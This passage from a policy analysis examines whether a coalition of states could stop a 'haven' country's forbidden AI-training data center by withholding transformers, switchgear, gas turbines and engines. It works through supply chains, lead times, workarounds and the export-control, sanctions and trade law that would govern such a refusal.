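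| Company | Home | Factories and expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy | Switzerland, with a Japanese parent | expanding in Germany, China, Vietnam, Australia, Brazil and North America |
| Siemens Energy | Germany | first US power transformer factory due in 2027 |
| HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung | South Korea | Korea and the United States |
| Toshiba | Japan | raising capacity in India by half by 2027 |
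| TBEA and China XD | China | large domestic factories |
| Astor | Türkiye | plans for factories in Spain and the United States |
| Končar | Croatia | three-quarters of new contracts are for export |
| Transformers & Rectifiers | India | fast-growing sales |

The United States is in a weak position to lead a refusal to sell transformers. It imports about 80% of its large power transformers, and the Climate Leadership Council reports that Mexico provides 34% of US transformer imports by value. Mexico sends about 95% of its transformer exports to the United States. Neither country supplies much to the rest of the world, so they have few sales to withhold.

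China is the world's largest producer of transformers. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) quotes an industry official who puts China's share of world output at about 60%. *China's Transformer Output Exceeds $43.5 Billion in 2025* (Transformer Technology, 2026) reports an estimate that China has more than half of world capacity. Both figures come from Chinese industry bodies and cover transformers of every size.

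China exported transformers worth 64.6 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in 2025, 36% more than the year before. The average price was about $28,000, while a 70 MVA unit costs more than $2 million, which suggests that most of the units were small.

Trade in transformers above 10 MVA is a better guide to what a haven could buy. The IEA valued it at $13.5 billion in 2023. China had a quarter of that trade, and together with South Korea, Türkiye and Italy it had half. The other half was spread over many countries, so supply is too dispersed to be a chokepoint.

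Many possible havens already buy power equipment from China. According to the IEA, nearly two-thirds of Latin America's imported power transformers come from there. Caixin Global's *China's power equipment exports jump 26%* (2026) reports that emerging economies, especially Saudi Arabia, drove the growth in Chinese exports in 2025. Even equipment sold under a Western brand may be made in China. The head of Hitachi Energy's business in China told Yicai that its plants there would help drive exports to Southeast Asia and the Middle East. If Switzerland and Japan joined a refusal but China did not, those plants would face conflicting pressure from the parent company's governments and Beijing.

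### Electrical steel is scarce in some places and plentiful in others

Every conventional power transformer needs grain-oriented steel, and fewer companies make this steel than make transformers. MarketPublishers lists the main producers, including Baowu and Shougang in China, Nippon Steel and JFE in Japan, POSCO in South Korea, thyssenkrupp in Germany, Stalprodukt in Poland and NLMK in Russia. The United States has one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs.

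Reports seem to disagree about whether this steel is scarce. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* names limited steel supply as a major cause of the transformer shortage. But the European Commission's *Notice of initiation of a safeguard investigation* (2026) estimates that steelmakers worldwide have about 630,000 tonnes of unused annual capacity, 64% more than the European Union consumes. EU imports of the steel rose from about 91,000 tonnes in 2021 to about 191,000 tonnes in the year to June 2025.

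Both claims can be right, because tariffs and differences in grade divide the steel market. American transformer companies have only one domestic steel supplier and pay duties on much of what they import. European steelmakers complain of too much competition, while European transformer companies still need to import some of the better grades.

China accounts for much of the growth. SMM's *Silicon Steel Landscape Undergoes Dramatic Changes* (2026) puts China's capacity for grain-oriented steel at 4.51 million tonnes at the end of 2025, more than double the 2020 figure, with over 2 million tonnes more planned. SMM's *Demand Surge! Boosting China's 2025 Annual Export Volume of Electrical Steel* reports exports of 666,300 tonnes in 2024, up 35% from 2023.

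In September 2026 the EU responded with provisional quotas and minimum prices, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes provisional safeguard measures on imports of grain-oriented electrical steel* (2026). Unusually, the measures also apply to steel already inside a finished transformer. An importer of a covered type of transformer has to declare the core's weight and pay €1,140 per tonne, according to Breeze in Busan's *Europe’s Electrical-Steel Safeguard Now Reaches Inside the Transformer* (2026). If a 70 MVA unit has a core of about 40 tonnes, the duty comes to €45,600, or around 2% of the unit's price.

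The measures protect European steelmakers and do not restrict supply to anyone outside Europe. But they show that customs officials can require traders to declare a hidden component. A supplier coalition that wanted to forbid transformer companies from using its steel in units for a haven could ask for similar declarations that also state the steel's origin.

Such a ban would probably not stop the example site. Its three transformer cores would contain about 120 tonnes of steel, or 0.02% of the world's unused annual capacity. As with high-bandwidth memory, the haven buys the steel inside a finished product, so the coalition would have to restrict the transformer manufacturer, and Chinese manufacturers have plenty of Chinese steel.

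Other components offer little more leverage. Germany's Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen leads the market in tap changers that work under load, but China's Huaming makes them too. Liao reports that China still falls short on the pressboard that insulates ultra-high-voltage transformers. Those transformers operate at several times the voltage of the example site's 230 kV substation, so the shortfall would not affect the site.

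### Switchgear

The example site's switchgear would include high-voltage circuit breakers at its substation and many smaller ones inside. US switchgear took an average of 44 weeks to arrive in the second quarter of 2025, and The Next Web reports that some suppliers have committed their output through 2028. According to Power Peak Digest, high-voltage breakers can take two to three years to arrive in Europe and North America. That is at least as long as the wait for a 70 MVA transformer.

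A coalition would face the same difficulty with circuit breakers as with transformers. Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy make both, and so do Chinese companies. Breakers are also easier to ship and to take from an existing substation. Refusing to sell both would be more disruptive than refusing to sell one, since a transformer can't operate safely without breakers, but the haven could buy both from the same willing country.

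### Could a refusal stop the example site?

A coalition without China would be unlikely to delay the site by much. The haven could order its three transformers from a Chinese factory when construction began, and the site would not be delayed if they arrived before construction ended.

If China joined, the haven would lose its fastest source but still have others. Even if all four of the largest exporters refused, the haven could turn to the remaining countries, which exported about $6.75 billion of power transformers in 2023. The example site's order would be about 0.1% of that. The coalition would need nearly every country with a capable factory, including India and several smaller exporters. Beijing would also have to police many companies, as Changzhou alone has more than 70 transformer exporters.

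Custom design gives a coalition some warning, because the manufacturer has to know the voltages, the climate and the characteristics of the grid, and the buyer's engineers often attend the final tests. But a state utility can truthfully order a 70 MVA unit for its national grid, and the specification doesn't show whether a town or a data center will use the power. Neighboring countries often use the same voltages, so a utility in a friendly neighboring country could also order the units and pass them on.

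The haven could avoid new large units altogether by using more small ones:

| Size of each unit | Units needed for 130 MVA | With one spare | Total capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MVA | 2 | 3 | 210 MVA |
| 20 MVA | 7 | 8 | 160 MVA |
| 10 MVA | 13 | 14 | 140 MVA |

More factories can make smaller transformers, and a site that uses them needs less spare capacity because losing one matters less. But they cost more per MVA and need more land and switchgear. They are rarely designed for the highest voltages, so the haven would have to connect them to a regional network whose own large transformers had capacity to spare. If the haven split the site into thirteen smaller ones, as low-communication training would allow, each would need only about 10 MVA and could draw power from a different part of the grid.

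A haven could also buy used transformers. Chopra and Boucher give a design life of 35 to 40 years, and many units stay in service longer. ESS News reports that some American developers are refurbishing old equipment while they wait for new units. A refurbished transformer may waste more energy and fail sooner than a new one, but a haven could accept both for a few years. Finding three that fit the local voltages could take time.

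The best source may be the haven's own grid. Its utilities already own transformers with the right voltages, and a government can order them to give some up. Suppose the country's peak demand is 10,000 MW and its substations have transformers with twice that capacity. The example site's 210 MVA would be about 1% of the total. Moving a 100-tonne transformer is expensive, but it takes weeks or months instead of years. The haven could also leave the transformers where they are and build the data center next to a closed smelter or steelworks with a suitable substation.

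This would be much harder for a small country. With a peak demand of 500 MW, the site would add a quarter to the national load, and the grid might lack both the transformers and the power stations to serve it. Such a haven would depend more on imports or have to generate electricity on site.

If a haven takes transformers from its own grid, the grid's other customers have less protection against failures until replacements arrive. To close this route, a coalition would also have to refuse to sell the replacements, which would restrict equipment for the whole national grid and harm civilians.

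### What happens after delivery

Once the transformers are running, the coalition has almost no further control over them. They need no software license and little routine maintenance beyond oil tests, new seals and occasional work on the tap changer, all of which a national utility's engineers already do. With a 35-year life, a transformer could power seven generations of accelerators if the haven replaced the accelerators every five years.

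Transformers fail too rarely for the need for replacements to restore the coalition's influence. If 1% failed each year, a site with three would lose one about every 33 years, and the other two could carry the full load until it was replaced. The haven could guard against a second failure by buying a fourth transformer for about $2.3 million and keeping spare bushings.

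## Could gas turbines and other generating plant be withheld?

A transformer doesn't generate electricity, so the example site also needs 125 MW of spare generating capacity. The haven has to buy generating equipment only if its grid can't supply that much, and the usual choice is then natural gas. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, a law firm's overview of the US electricity shortage, forecasts that through the late 2020s gas will account for 80 to 90% of new American plants that can run on demand.

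Gas turbines burn fuel continuously, which suits large, steady loads such as a training cluster. Three major manufacturers are GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. The governments of those countries could plausibly agree to block turbine sales to a haven. This would matter most if the haven had no spare power and no other supplier.

### How many turbines the example site needs

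Turbines of about 50 MW would suit the site. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, mentions a 52 MW plant in South Carolina that runs on a GE Vernova turbine. Three 50 MW machines can carry the site's 125 MW, but not if one of them stops:

| Turbines bought | All running | One out of service | Two out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| 4 | 200 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW |
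| 5 | 250 MW | 200 MW | 150 MW |

With four turbines, the site can run at full load even if one is out of service. With five, it can do so with one down for maintenance and another lost without warning. A haven that could get only three might still manage. With one out, it could power four-fifths of its accelerators and pause the rest until the repair was finished.

### How long buyers wait

All three manufacturers reported growing order books in the summer of 2026. The gigawatt figures come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026).

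| Company | Backlog | Wait for a new buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | delivery in 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of orders | about three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW | order book of about five years |

Jaffe gives both figures for Mitsubishi, the higher one for large machines alone. The five-year estimate comes from The Next Web.

GE Vernova's total includes customers who have only reserved a place in the queue, so its lead over Siemens Energy is smaller than it looks. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expected 90 to 100 GW of orders and reservations combined by the end of its 2026 fiscal year.

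The queue has lengthened quickly. GE Vernova (2025) reported 55 GW of orders and reservations for the middle of 2025, and a year later the total had more than doubled. In the second quarter of 2026 the company shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW. Phillips (2026) reports in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* that third-quarter orders nearly doubled from a year earlier, though this figure covers the whole company, which also makes grid equipment and wind turbines.

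These totals are a poor guide to the wait for a 50 MW machine because they combine turbines of very different sizes. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add another 15. If these include its 50 MW models, the haven might have a shorter wait than a utility that needs a very large machine.

The haven's order would also be small. Five turbines are about a week's shipments at GE Vernova's second-quarter rate. S&P Global quotes a Siemens Energy executive as saying customers pay a premium for faster delivery and that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency". A wealthy haven could pay that premium too, so the shortage alone would not keep it from getting turbines.

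As with memory and switches, the shortage means a manufacturer would lose little by refusing a sale. Siemens Energy's chief executive said in August that demand from data centers and the United States had led many other customers to postpone their decisions.

Refusing to sell to a haven may become more expensive for manufacturers as they expand their factories. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, and GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW a year to 30 GW in 2030. An analyst at BNP Paribas thinks GE Vernova's expansion will depend on firm orders, and the company said it was too early to predict when it would sell its 2032 production. The industry has reason for caution, because an American boom in power plants around 2000 ended abruptly after the Enron scandal. If data center demand fell after the new capacity opened, manufacturers would have more to lose by turning down a haven's orders.

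### Would three governments be enough?

Any other country whose companies can make a suitable turbine would have to join the three governments. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year. GE Vernova's current capacity and Siemens Energy's planned deliveries for 2026 together come to about 35 GW, less than a third of that. Mitsubishi will supply part of the rest. Either other manufacturers make a substantial share, or the forecast exceeds what the factories can deliver.

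Even 1% of a 110 GW market would be 1.1 GW, more than four times what the example site would need for five turbines.

As with transformers, no one can tell from a turbine order what the electricity is for. In June 2026 Siemens Energy confirmed that it would supply turbines from Germany for two power plants in Oman with a combined capacity of 2.6 GW. Nothing suggests that Oman plans to host forbidden computing, but a haven that placed an order of that size could run the example site on less than 5% of the output. To prevent this, the coalition would have to block power plants meant for the whole country, or sell them on conditions that it could not easily enforce once the plants were running.

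Washington may gain some influence over other power equipment through GE Vernova, which also makes transformers and switchgear. In October 2026 the company agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes transformer bushings. Phillips reports a price of $9 billion and an expected closing in late 2027. Once the deal closes, a single US order to GE Vernova could stop its sales of turbines, transformers and bushings, though the haven could still buy transformers from China.

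### Piston engines

A haven that was denied turbines could generate its power with reciprocating (piston) engines. Foley & Lardner put the typical lead time for these engines at one to three years, compared with two to four for large turbines. The turbine estimate already looks too short for GE Vernova, which is selling turbines for delivery in 2031. The engines use more fuel and produce more emissions for the same electricity, but this is unlikely to deter a haven that wants power quickly.

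Engines come in smaller units than turbines, so the site needs less spare capacity. If each engine produces 10 MW, 13 can carry the load and two more can be held in reserve, for a total of 150 MW, compared with 250 MW for five turbines. This advantage disappears if the haven splits the site into 13 small data centers with separate power supplies, because each would need a spare engine and the haven would have to buy 26.

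A coalition would have to persuade a different set of companies to refuse to sell engines to the haven. Foley & Lardner names Finland's Wärtsilä and the American companies Caterpillar and Cummins as the main suppliers. All three are based in countries that might join a coalition, but the haven could again look for a manufacturer elsewhere.

### Fuel and service after delivery

Generating plant may give a coalition more influence after delivery than transformers do, because it burns fuel. Suppose the turbines convert 35% of the energy in the gas into electricity. In a day, the example site uses

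125 MW × 24 hours ÷ 0.35 ≈ 8,600 megawatt-hours of gas,

or about 28 million cubic feet. A haven that imports its gas has to keep buying that much for as long as the site runs.

The United States is the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, so it could refuse to supply a haven that depended on its cargoes. But the site would use only about 0.2% of American export capacity, and another exporter could easily replace those cargoes. If the haven also used imported gas for its towns and factories, it could give the data center priority. The coalition would then have to cut off most of the country's gas to stop the site, which would harm civilians first.

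Refusing service would be easier to aim at particular machines. GE Vernova builds and maintains gas turbines, and a coalition could order it to stop supplying parts and repairs to a haven. This would be useful if the coalition discovered the forbidden computing only after the turbines had arrived, or if it wanted to offer to restore service in return for the haven's signature.

The pressure created by a refusal of service would depend on how long a turbine can run without its manufacturer's help and on whether another company could do the work. The haven could prepare by ordering spare parts with the turbines. If it had five turbines of the same model, it could also take parts from two to keep the other three running. A refusal would therefore put more pressure on the haven if the coalition had already prevented it from stockpiling spare parts and extra turbines.

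### Havens with power to spare

An energy exporter with unused power stations would be the least exposed to these measures. It would need no new turbines or engines, and it could fuel the existing plants itself. If it normally sold electricity to its neighbors, it could supply the example site by selling them 125 MW less, though it would lose the revenue from those exports.

A country without a surplus could still take the power from other customers. On a 10,000 MW grid, the government might free enough by closing one large factory or paying several to use less. On a 500 MW grid, diverting that much would probably cause blackouts unless the haven built new plants. A refusal to sell generators would therefore most affect a small country that is already short of electricity and imports its fuel.

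## What law would let states withhold ordinary equipment?

A government can stop a sale only if it has a law that covers both the goods and the seller. Few laws now cover the sale of a switch, a transceiver, a transformer or a gas turbine to a country that isn't under sanctions. Export-control lists focus on weapons and the goods used to make them, and most data center equipment isn't listed because it has so many ordinary buyers.

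| Equipment | Usual class under US export rules | Customs code |
|---|---|---|
| Data center switch | 5A991, or 5A992 or 5A002 if it encrypts traffic | 8517.62 |
| Optical transceiver | 5A991 or EAR99 | 8517.62 |
| Oil-filled transformer above 10 MVA | EAR99 | 8504.23 |
| Circuit breaker for 72.5 kV or more | EAR99 | 8535.29 |
| Gas turbine above 5 MW | usually EAR99 | 8411.82 |

The customs codes come from the Harmonized System, which nearly every country uses to set tariffs. Control lists mostly define goods by performance, while customs codes define them by kind. An official can therefore restrict every transformer under code 8504.23 without defining a "data center transformer."

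### What US law can cover

BIS's *Part 734* sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods made with American parts or technology. A used American-made switch in a Dubai warehouse is therefore still under US jurisdiction. But the seller needs a license only if another part of the EAR requires one, and usually none does for EAR99 goods going to an unsanctioned country.

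The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could change this by adding large transformers or fast switches to its control list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, or when a restriction would "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". Enforcing an AI agreement would fit the foreign-policy ground, so BIS wouldn't need to argue that a transformer is a military item. It could also act quickly by putting the goods in a temporary class, the 0Y521 series, while it decides where they belong.

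Listing works better for specialized goods than for transformers. Congress acknowledged in the same act that controls are generally less effective when only one country imposes them on goods that are widely available elsewhere. Every exporter of such goods would also have to check a new entry on the list, even if BIS required licenses only for shipments to the haven.

An end-use rule applies to any item the exporter knows will serve a forbidden purpose. BIS already has one that covers any item under the EAR, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will be used to make chips at an advanced factory in China. BIS could write a similar rule for data centers that do forbidden training. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't escape the rule by not asking. But the rule would rarely catch a transformer order from a national utility, because such an order gives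 the exporter no reason for suspicion.

The control on data centers that BIS introduced in November 2026 is also an end-use rule, but it covers only accelerators and related computing goods. BIS (2026) said it wanted the controls on remote access to match those on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule has license requirements for five more countries but exempts many sales to US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports them. A coalition that copied this exemption would leave a gap, because an American company could also run forbidden work in a haven.

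BIS can restrict a buyer by name through the Entity List. BIS says its license requirements for listed buyers in most cases cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. If BIS listed the haven's data center company, an American manufacturer would need a license to sell it even a circuit breaker.

The haven's obvious response is to set up another company. BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which covers listed firms' subsidiaries, but suspended the rule during the 2025 trade talks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. Even in force, the rule wouldn't cover a new company owned directly by the haven's government, unless BIS had listed the government body that owned it.

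An embargo on the whole country avoids these problems, because the exporter only has to know where the goods are going. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 746*, a copy of the relevant part of the EAR, has sections on Cuba, Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Russia and Belarus, and occupied regions of Ukraine. The restrictions differ widely, and the strictest cover almost all goods except items such as food and medicine. An embargo that strict would put the haven's hospitals and water pumps under the same licensing system as the data center.

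### When American parts bring foreign goods under US law

Most of the world's transformers and many of its turbines are made outside the United States, but they may contain American parts. Under the EAR's de minimis rule, US export law applies to such equipment when the American share of its value exceeds a threshold, which is 25% for most goods and destinations. The threshold is 10% for countries in Group E, which the United States treats as supporters of terrorism or has placed under its own embargo.

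Only "controlled" content counts, meaning parts that would need a US license if the exporter sent them to the same destination separately. Suppose a German company sells a 50 MW turbine for $25 million, including $3 million of ordinary American parts:

$3 million ÷ $25 million = 12%.

| US policy toward the haven | Controlled American share | Threshold | Does US law cover the turbine? |
|---|---|---|---|
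| No license needed for the parts | 0% | 25% | no |
| License needed for the parts | 12% | 25% | no |
| License needed, and haven in Group E | 12% | 10% | yes |

Washington could bring this turbine under its law by treating the haven much as it treats Iran or Cuba. But if the German manufacturer replaced $500,000 of American parts with European ones, the American share would fall to exactly 10% and the turbine would be exempt again. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to buy fewer American parts.

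A few items have no minimum share. For example, the EAR still covers several kinds of American know-how for the hottest parts of gas turbine engines, no matter how little of it a foreign company uses. This could matter for repairs, because an engineer who sent such know-how to a haven might need a license even if the turbine itself did not.

The de minimis rule is weaker for transceivers. It counts only American-made parts, and the signal processor in a fast transceiver is usually made in Taiwan, though an American company designs it. To control these transceivers, BIS would probably need a foreign direct product rule, which it also used for Korean memory.

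### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The president can also impose an embargo under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, but must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. A foreign data center training dangerous AI could plausibly qualify.

In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The act doesn't mention tariffs or duties, and six of the nine justices concluded that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them. The ruling leaves embargo powers in place, so the president can still use the act to "prevent or prohibit" exports in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

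Opponents of an embargo could cite the part of the opinion in which Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues wrote that Congress must clearly authorize powers of great economic importance, even in an emergency statute. But only those three justices signed that part, and the authorization to prohibit exports is about as clear as such language gets, so a challenge to an export ban on one small country would probably fail.

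The ruling weakens the pressure Washington can put on countries that keep supplying a haven. In August 2025 Trump used IEEPA to add a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. A president can no longer use IEEPA to impose such a tariff on a country that sells transformers to a haven. The act still allows a complete ban on that country's goods, but a threat to ban all imports from India or South Korea would be hard to believe.

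IEEPA sanctions bind Americans and anyone who deals in property under US control. They can also extend to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, so they could stop a sale from a GE Vernova factory in Europe regardless of the EAR's de minimis rule. The sanctions on Iran are more lenient toward independent foreign companies. A Treasury regulation reproduced on CustomsMobile exempts a foreign product from one of their main bans if restricted American parts make up less than 10% of its value.

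### How customs codes were used against Russia

The best precedent for withholding ordinary equipment is the export-control campaign against Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States first required licenses to export anything on its control list to Russia. According to the National Law Review, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then gradually restricted EAR99 goods, which are not on that list, by listing their customs codes.

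A rule published in the Federal Register (2022) that March made the crucial change. An older control on oil and gas equipment had applied when the exporter knew that the goods were for certain deepwater, Arctic or shale projects, or couldn't find out. The new rule required a license for every item on a list if it was going to Russia, whatever its use. BIS then lengthened the list:

| In force from | Codes added | Scope |
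|---|---|---|
| May 9, 2022 | 205 | a mixture of goods, to match EU controls more closely |
| May 19, 2023 | 1,224 | all remaining machinery, electrical goods and instruments |
| June 12, 2024 | 522 | everything in 18 more chapters of the customs schedule |

BIS's *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russian Industry Sectors Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022) set a policy of denial for these goods, with case-by-case review for health, safety and humanitarian needs. The goods added in May 2022 included birch veneer, which has no obvious connection with weapons. BIS wanted to limit Russia's revenue and ability to withstand sanctions, as well as its military supplies. Shipments already on their way could continue.

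BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2023) expanded the list to all of chapters 84, 85 and 90, which include the turbines, transformers, switchgear, switches and transceivers that a data center needs. This brought the list to more than 2,000 entries, by BIS's count. BIS argued that covering entire chapters made compliance simpler because exporters no longer had to work out which machines were on the list. Large gas turbines and network equipment also appeared on a separate American list of "luxury goods" for Russia.

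BIS expected the 2022 expansion to produce 670 more license applications a year, the 2023 expansion 125, and the 2024 expansion five. The fall suggests that most exporters had by then stopped trading with Russia or saw no point in applying. Controlling goods by customs code under a policy of denial therefore creates little work for a licensing office, though customs officers and companies still have to detect false declarations.

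The European Union used the same method. Article 3k of its Regulation 833/2014 bans exports to Russia of goods that could strengthen Russian industry, and an annex lists those goods by customs code. Later sanctions packages added more goods to the annex, including power equipment. The ban also covers indirect sales and related services such as financing and technical help, so a European engineer may not install banned equipment in Russia.

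The United States encouraged other governments to adopt export controls like its own by giving up some of its jurisdiction. Its foreign direct product rule for Russia exempted exports from countries that had committed to similar controls, so a manufacturer in Germany or Japan would mainly follow its own government's law. A coalition against a haven could offer the same bargain, which allies may find easier to accept than American orders to their companies.

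### Goods that reached Russia anyway

Traders soon found other routes to Russia. In 2022 European exports to Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Armenia rose steeply while exports to Russia fell sharply, and dealers in Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong sent electronics on to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. China also sold Russia much more of what it produced itself, and its total exports to Russia rose from about $68 billion in 2021 to $111 billion in 2023.

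Some exporters gave the wrong customs code. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) extended controls to whole chapters of customs codes, partly to stop exporters from relabeling restricted products as similar unrestricted ones. The same rule put eight addresses on the Entity List, which lets BIS restrict any company that uses them, including new ones.

A complete embargo doesn't stop small parts either. In early 2023 BIS reported that investigators had found American-branded parts in Iranian drones on the battlefield in Ukraine, although Iran was already under comprehensive export restrictions. BIS responded with a customs-code list for Iran as well.

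Banks proved easier to deter than traders. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and China began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Turkish exports to Russia fell sharply in early 2024. A coalition could similarly threaten banks that finance a haven's data center, but a government can also pay in gold, oil or a currency that the United States doesn't control.

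This evidence mostly concerns electronics, which are more like transceivers than transformers. Smugglers can fit a thousand modules in a van, but moving a 100-tonne transformer takes a special truck and a crane. Russia turned to other manufacturers for turbines. In October 2022 an Iranian official announced a contract to supply Russia with 40 gas turbines, and Russia continued work on its own 110 MW model. The announcement doesn't prove that Iran delivered the turbines, but it does suggest that countries already under embargo may be willing to supply a haven, since they have less to lose.

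A haven would be weaker than Russia in some ways, because Russia has a large industrial base and many land borders. But Russia needed a steady flow of parts for a war, while a haven could equip a data center with a few shipments. A leak too small to meet Russia's need for components could still supply the example site's transceivers.

### European, Japanese and Korean powers

EU Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. It has a common control list, but national authorities decide on licenses. Few ordinary transformers or turbines would be on the list. For unlisted goods, Article 4 requires a license mainly when they may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo. Training a forbidden civilian model fits neither description well.

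Article 9 gives national governments more discretion, letting them ban or require licenses for exports of unlisted dual-use goods on grounds of public security or human rights. A government could argue that a turbine is a dual-use item because armies also need electricity, though that would stretch the purpose of the regulation.

Germany can act faster under its Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The economy ministry can block a single transaction that endangers essential security interests or could seriously disturb Germany's foreign relations. The order expires after six months unless the government replaces it with a general regulation. The company could challenge the order in court, and the government would also have to justify it under EU trade law.

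EU sanctions are the most secure legal basis. The Council, which represents the national governments, must agree unanimously on a foreign-policy decision before a regulation can make it binding on every company in the EU. A single government friendly to the haven could therefore block the sanctions. The Council must also renew most sanctions regularly, so a haven might prefer winning over one member government to finding a new supplier.

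Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government restrict exports to carry out a treaty or to contribute to international efforts for peace. Japanese ministers used the act to restrict exports of industrial goods to Russia. If Japan signed an AI agreement that required members to withhold equipment, carrying out that agreement would be a legal ground for restricting exports.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act also allows trade restrictions to fulfill treaty duties and maintain international peace. Seoul expanded its special licensing list for Russia and Belarus from 57 items to 798 in April 2023, and later expanded it again. South Korea could therefore restrict transformer exports to a haven under existing procedures. In all these places, the main obstacle is political, since the governments have used the necessary legal powers within the past few years.

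### China's claims over goods made abroad

China can restrict almost anything that leaves its territory. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government maintain a control list, impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted goods, and ban exports to particular countries or buyers. The government could put large transformers under a temporary control at short notice.

China has also begun to claim authority over goods made elsewhere, as the United States has long done. In October 2025 it announced rare-earth controls that, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), for the first time covered foreign products made with Chinese materials. A covered product needed a Chinese license if controlled Chinese material made up at least 0.1% of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%.

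China never put this rule to a full test. After trade talks it suspended the October controls for one year, while the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule. When the year ended, neither government let its measure take effect, but neither withdrew it:

- On November 9, 2026, China extended the pause to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The American suspension now runs to the same date.
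- Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported a similar extension, to January 27, for a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). So did its licensing of seven other rare earths, including two for powerful magnets.

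Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two-month extensions of these measures suggest that both sides want to keep them for bargaining. This is a poor basis for joint action against a haven, because either government could trade its cooperation for a concession elsewhere.

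China can also obstruct American controls. Its rules against foreign sanctions allow it to forbid companies from complying with those controls and to let Chinese parties sue companies whose compliance harms them. A Chinese manufacturer could then break American law if it supplied a haven and Chinese law if it refused.

### What international law allows

Under customary international law, a state may generally stop trading with another. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat United States economic pressure on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, but it found that the American embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. A coalition member would therefore have to check its own treaties with the haven.

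The most important legal constraint on withholding equipment would usually be the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods. Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on exports to other members, and Article I requires members to treat one another equally. An embargo on a single haven that belonged to the WTO would conflict with both articles unless an exception applied.

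Article XXI allows a member to take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether its measures qualify. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit trade. It held that panels can examine whether an emergency exists, and described an emergency as armed conflict, a serious crisis or something comparable. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met that standard.

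Nobody has tested whether a forbidden training run would justify invoking GATT's security exception. The coalition's case would be stronger if many governments had already declared such training a danger to the world, and weaker if its members were known to be doing the same work. GATT's Article XX also allows measures necessary to protect human life, provided they don't discriminate unjustifiably. Members that withheld equipment from an outsider while breaking the agreement's limits at home would have trouble meeting that condition.

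GATT also permits temporary export limits to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods. Transformers are in short supply, so a state might be tempted to use this exception, but it would find it hard to argue that it was conserving supplies if it kept selling transformers to everyone except the haven.

A WTO complaint would take years to protect a haven, if it did so at all. A member that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Even if the haven won a final ruling, its remedy would be to restrict its own trade with much larger economies.

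The United Nations Security Council could remove most of these doubts. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can use Article 41 of the UN Charter to order all members to interrupt some or all economic relations with a country. Such an order takes priority over other treaties, and GATT has a specific exception for it. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

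The UN Security Council has already banned exports of the kind of equipment a data center needs. In December 2017, Resolution 2397 prohibited all exports to North Korea of goods in customs chapters 84 and 85, which cover machinery and electrical equipment. China and Russia voted for it after a series of North Korean nuclear and missile tests, but a haven's AI work might alarm the permanent members less. Support can also fade, as it did in March 2024 when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

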